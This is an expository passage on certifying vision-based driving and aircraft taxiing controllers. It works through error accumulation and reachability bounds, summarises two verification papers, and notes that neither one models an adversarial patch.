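Certifying every image the car could record would still not be enough, because permitted errors can add up. In the earlier lane example, the policy corrects a fraction k of the car's offset s in each frame. If the permitted error moves the car by at most η metres per frame, then for k between 0 and 1

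|sₜ₊₁| ≤ (1 − k) · |sₜ| + η

and a car that starts in the centre never drifts further than η/k. To stay within the 0.735 metres that Sato and colleagues used for highways, a policy with k = 0.2 can tolerate an error of 14.7 centimetres per frame. With k = 0.02, it can tolerate only 1.5 centimetres, and with k = 0 any constant error eventually pushes the car out of its lane. The certificate limits η, but k depends on how the policy steers from other positions and how the vehicle responds.

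Reachability analysis includes these effects by following a set of states through the loop. Suppose a car starts anywhere within 0.4 metres of the lane centre, its policy corrects between 15% and 25% of the offset in each frame, and other errors move it by at most 0.05 metres per frame. After one frame, the car is within 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.39 metres of the centre. Because this range lies inside the starting range, the same argument applies to every later frame, and the car never goes beyond 0.4 metres.

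Camera-based controllers are difficult to verify because no simple formula gives the image for each position. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to turn the position of a taxiing aircraft into a plausible camera picture. They connected the generator to the controller to form a single network with only a few inputs, which existing verification tools could analyse. They proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and guide it towards the centre. The proof assumes that the model of the aircraft's motion is right and covers only pictures the generator can produce.

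In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) compute the states from which a controller will eventually cause a failure. They use a simulator to find what the controller does in many different states, then work backwards from failure. For instance, if a policy steers outwards whenever the car is more than 0.6 metres off centre, the set includes every position beyond 0.6 metres, even if the car is still in its lane until 0.735 metres. They applied the method to an indoor robot and a taxiing aircraft. The computed set is an approximation that depends on the simulator's images and the motion model, so the method is better suited to finding failures than to proving that none exist.

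Neither analysis includes an attacker. To cover a patch, either one would have to account for the most harmful permitted image at every position the vehicle could reach. As with the state-by-state attacker in the section on reinforcement learning, the resulting guarantee would be stricter than a fixed printed object requires.
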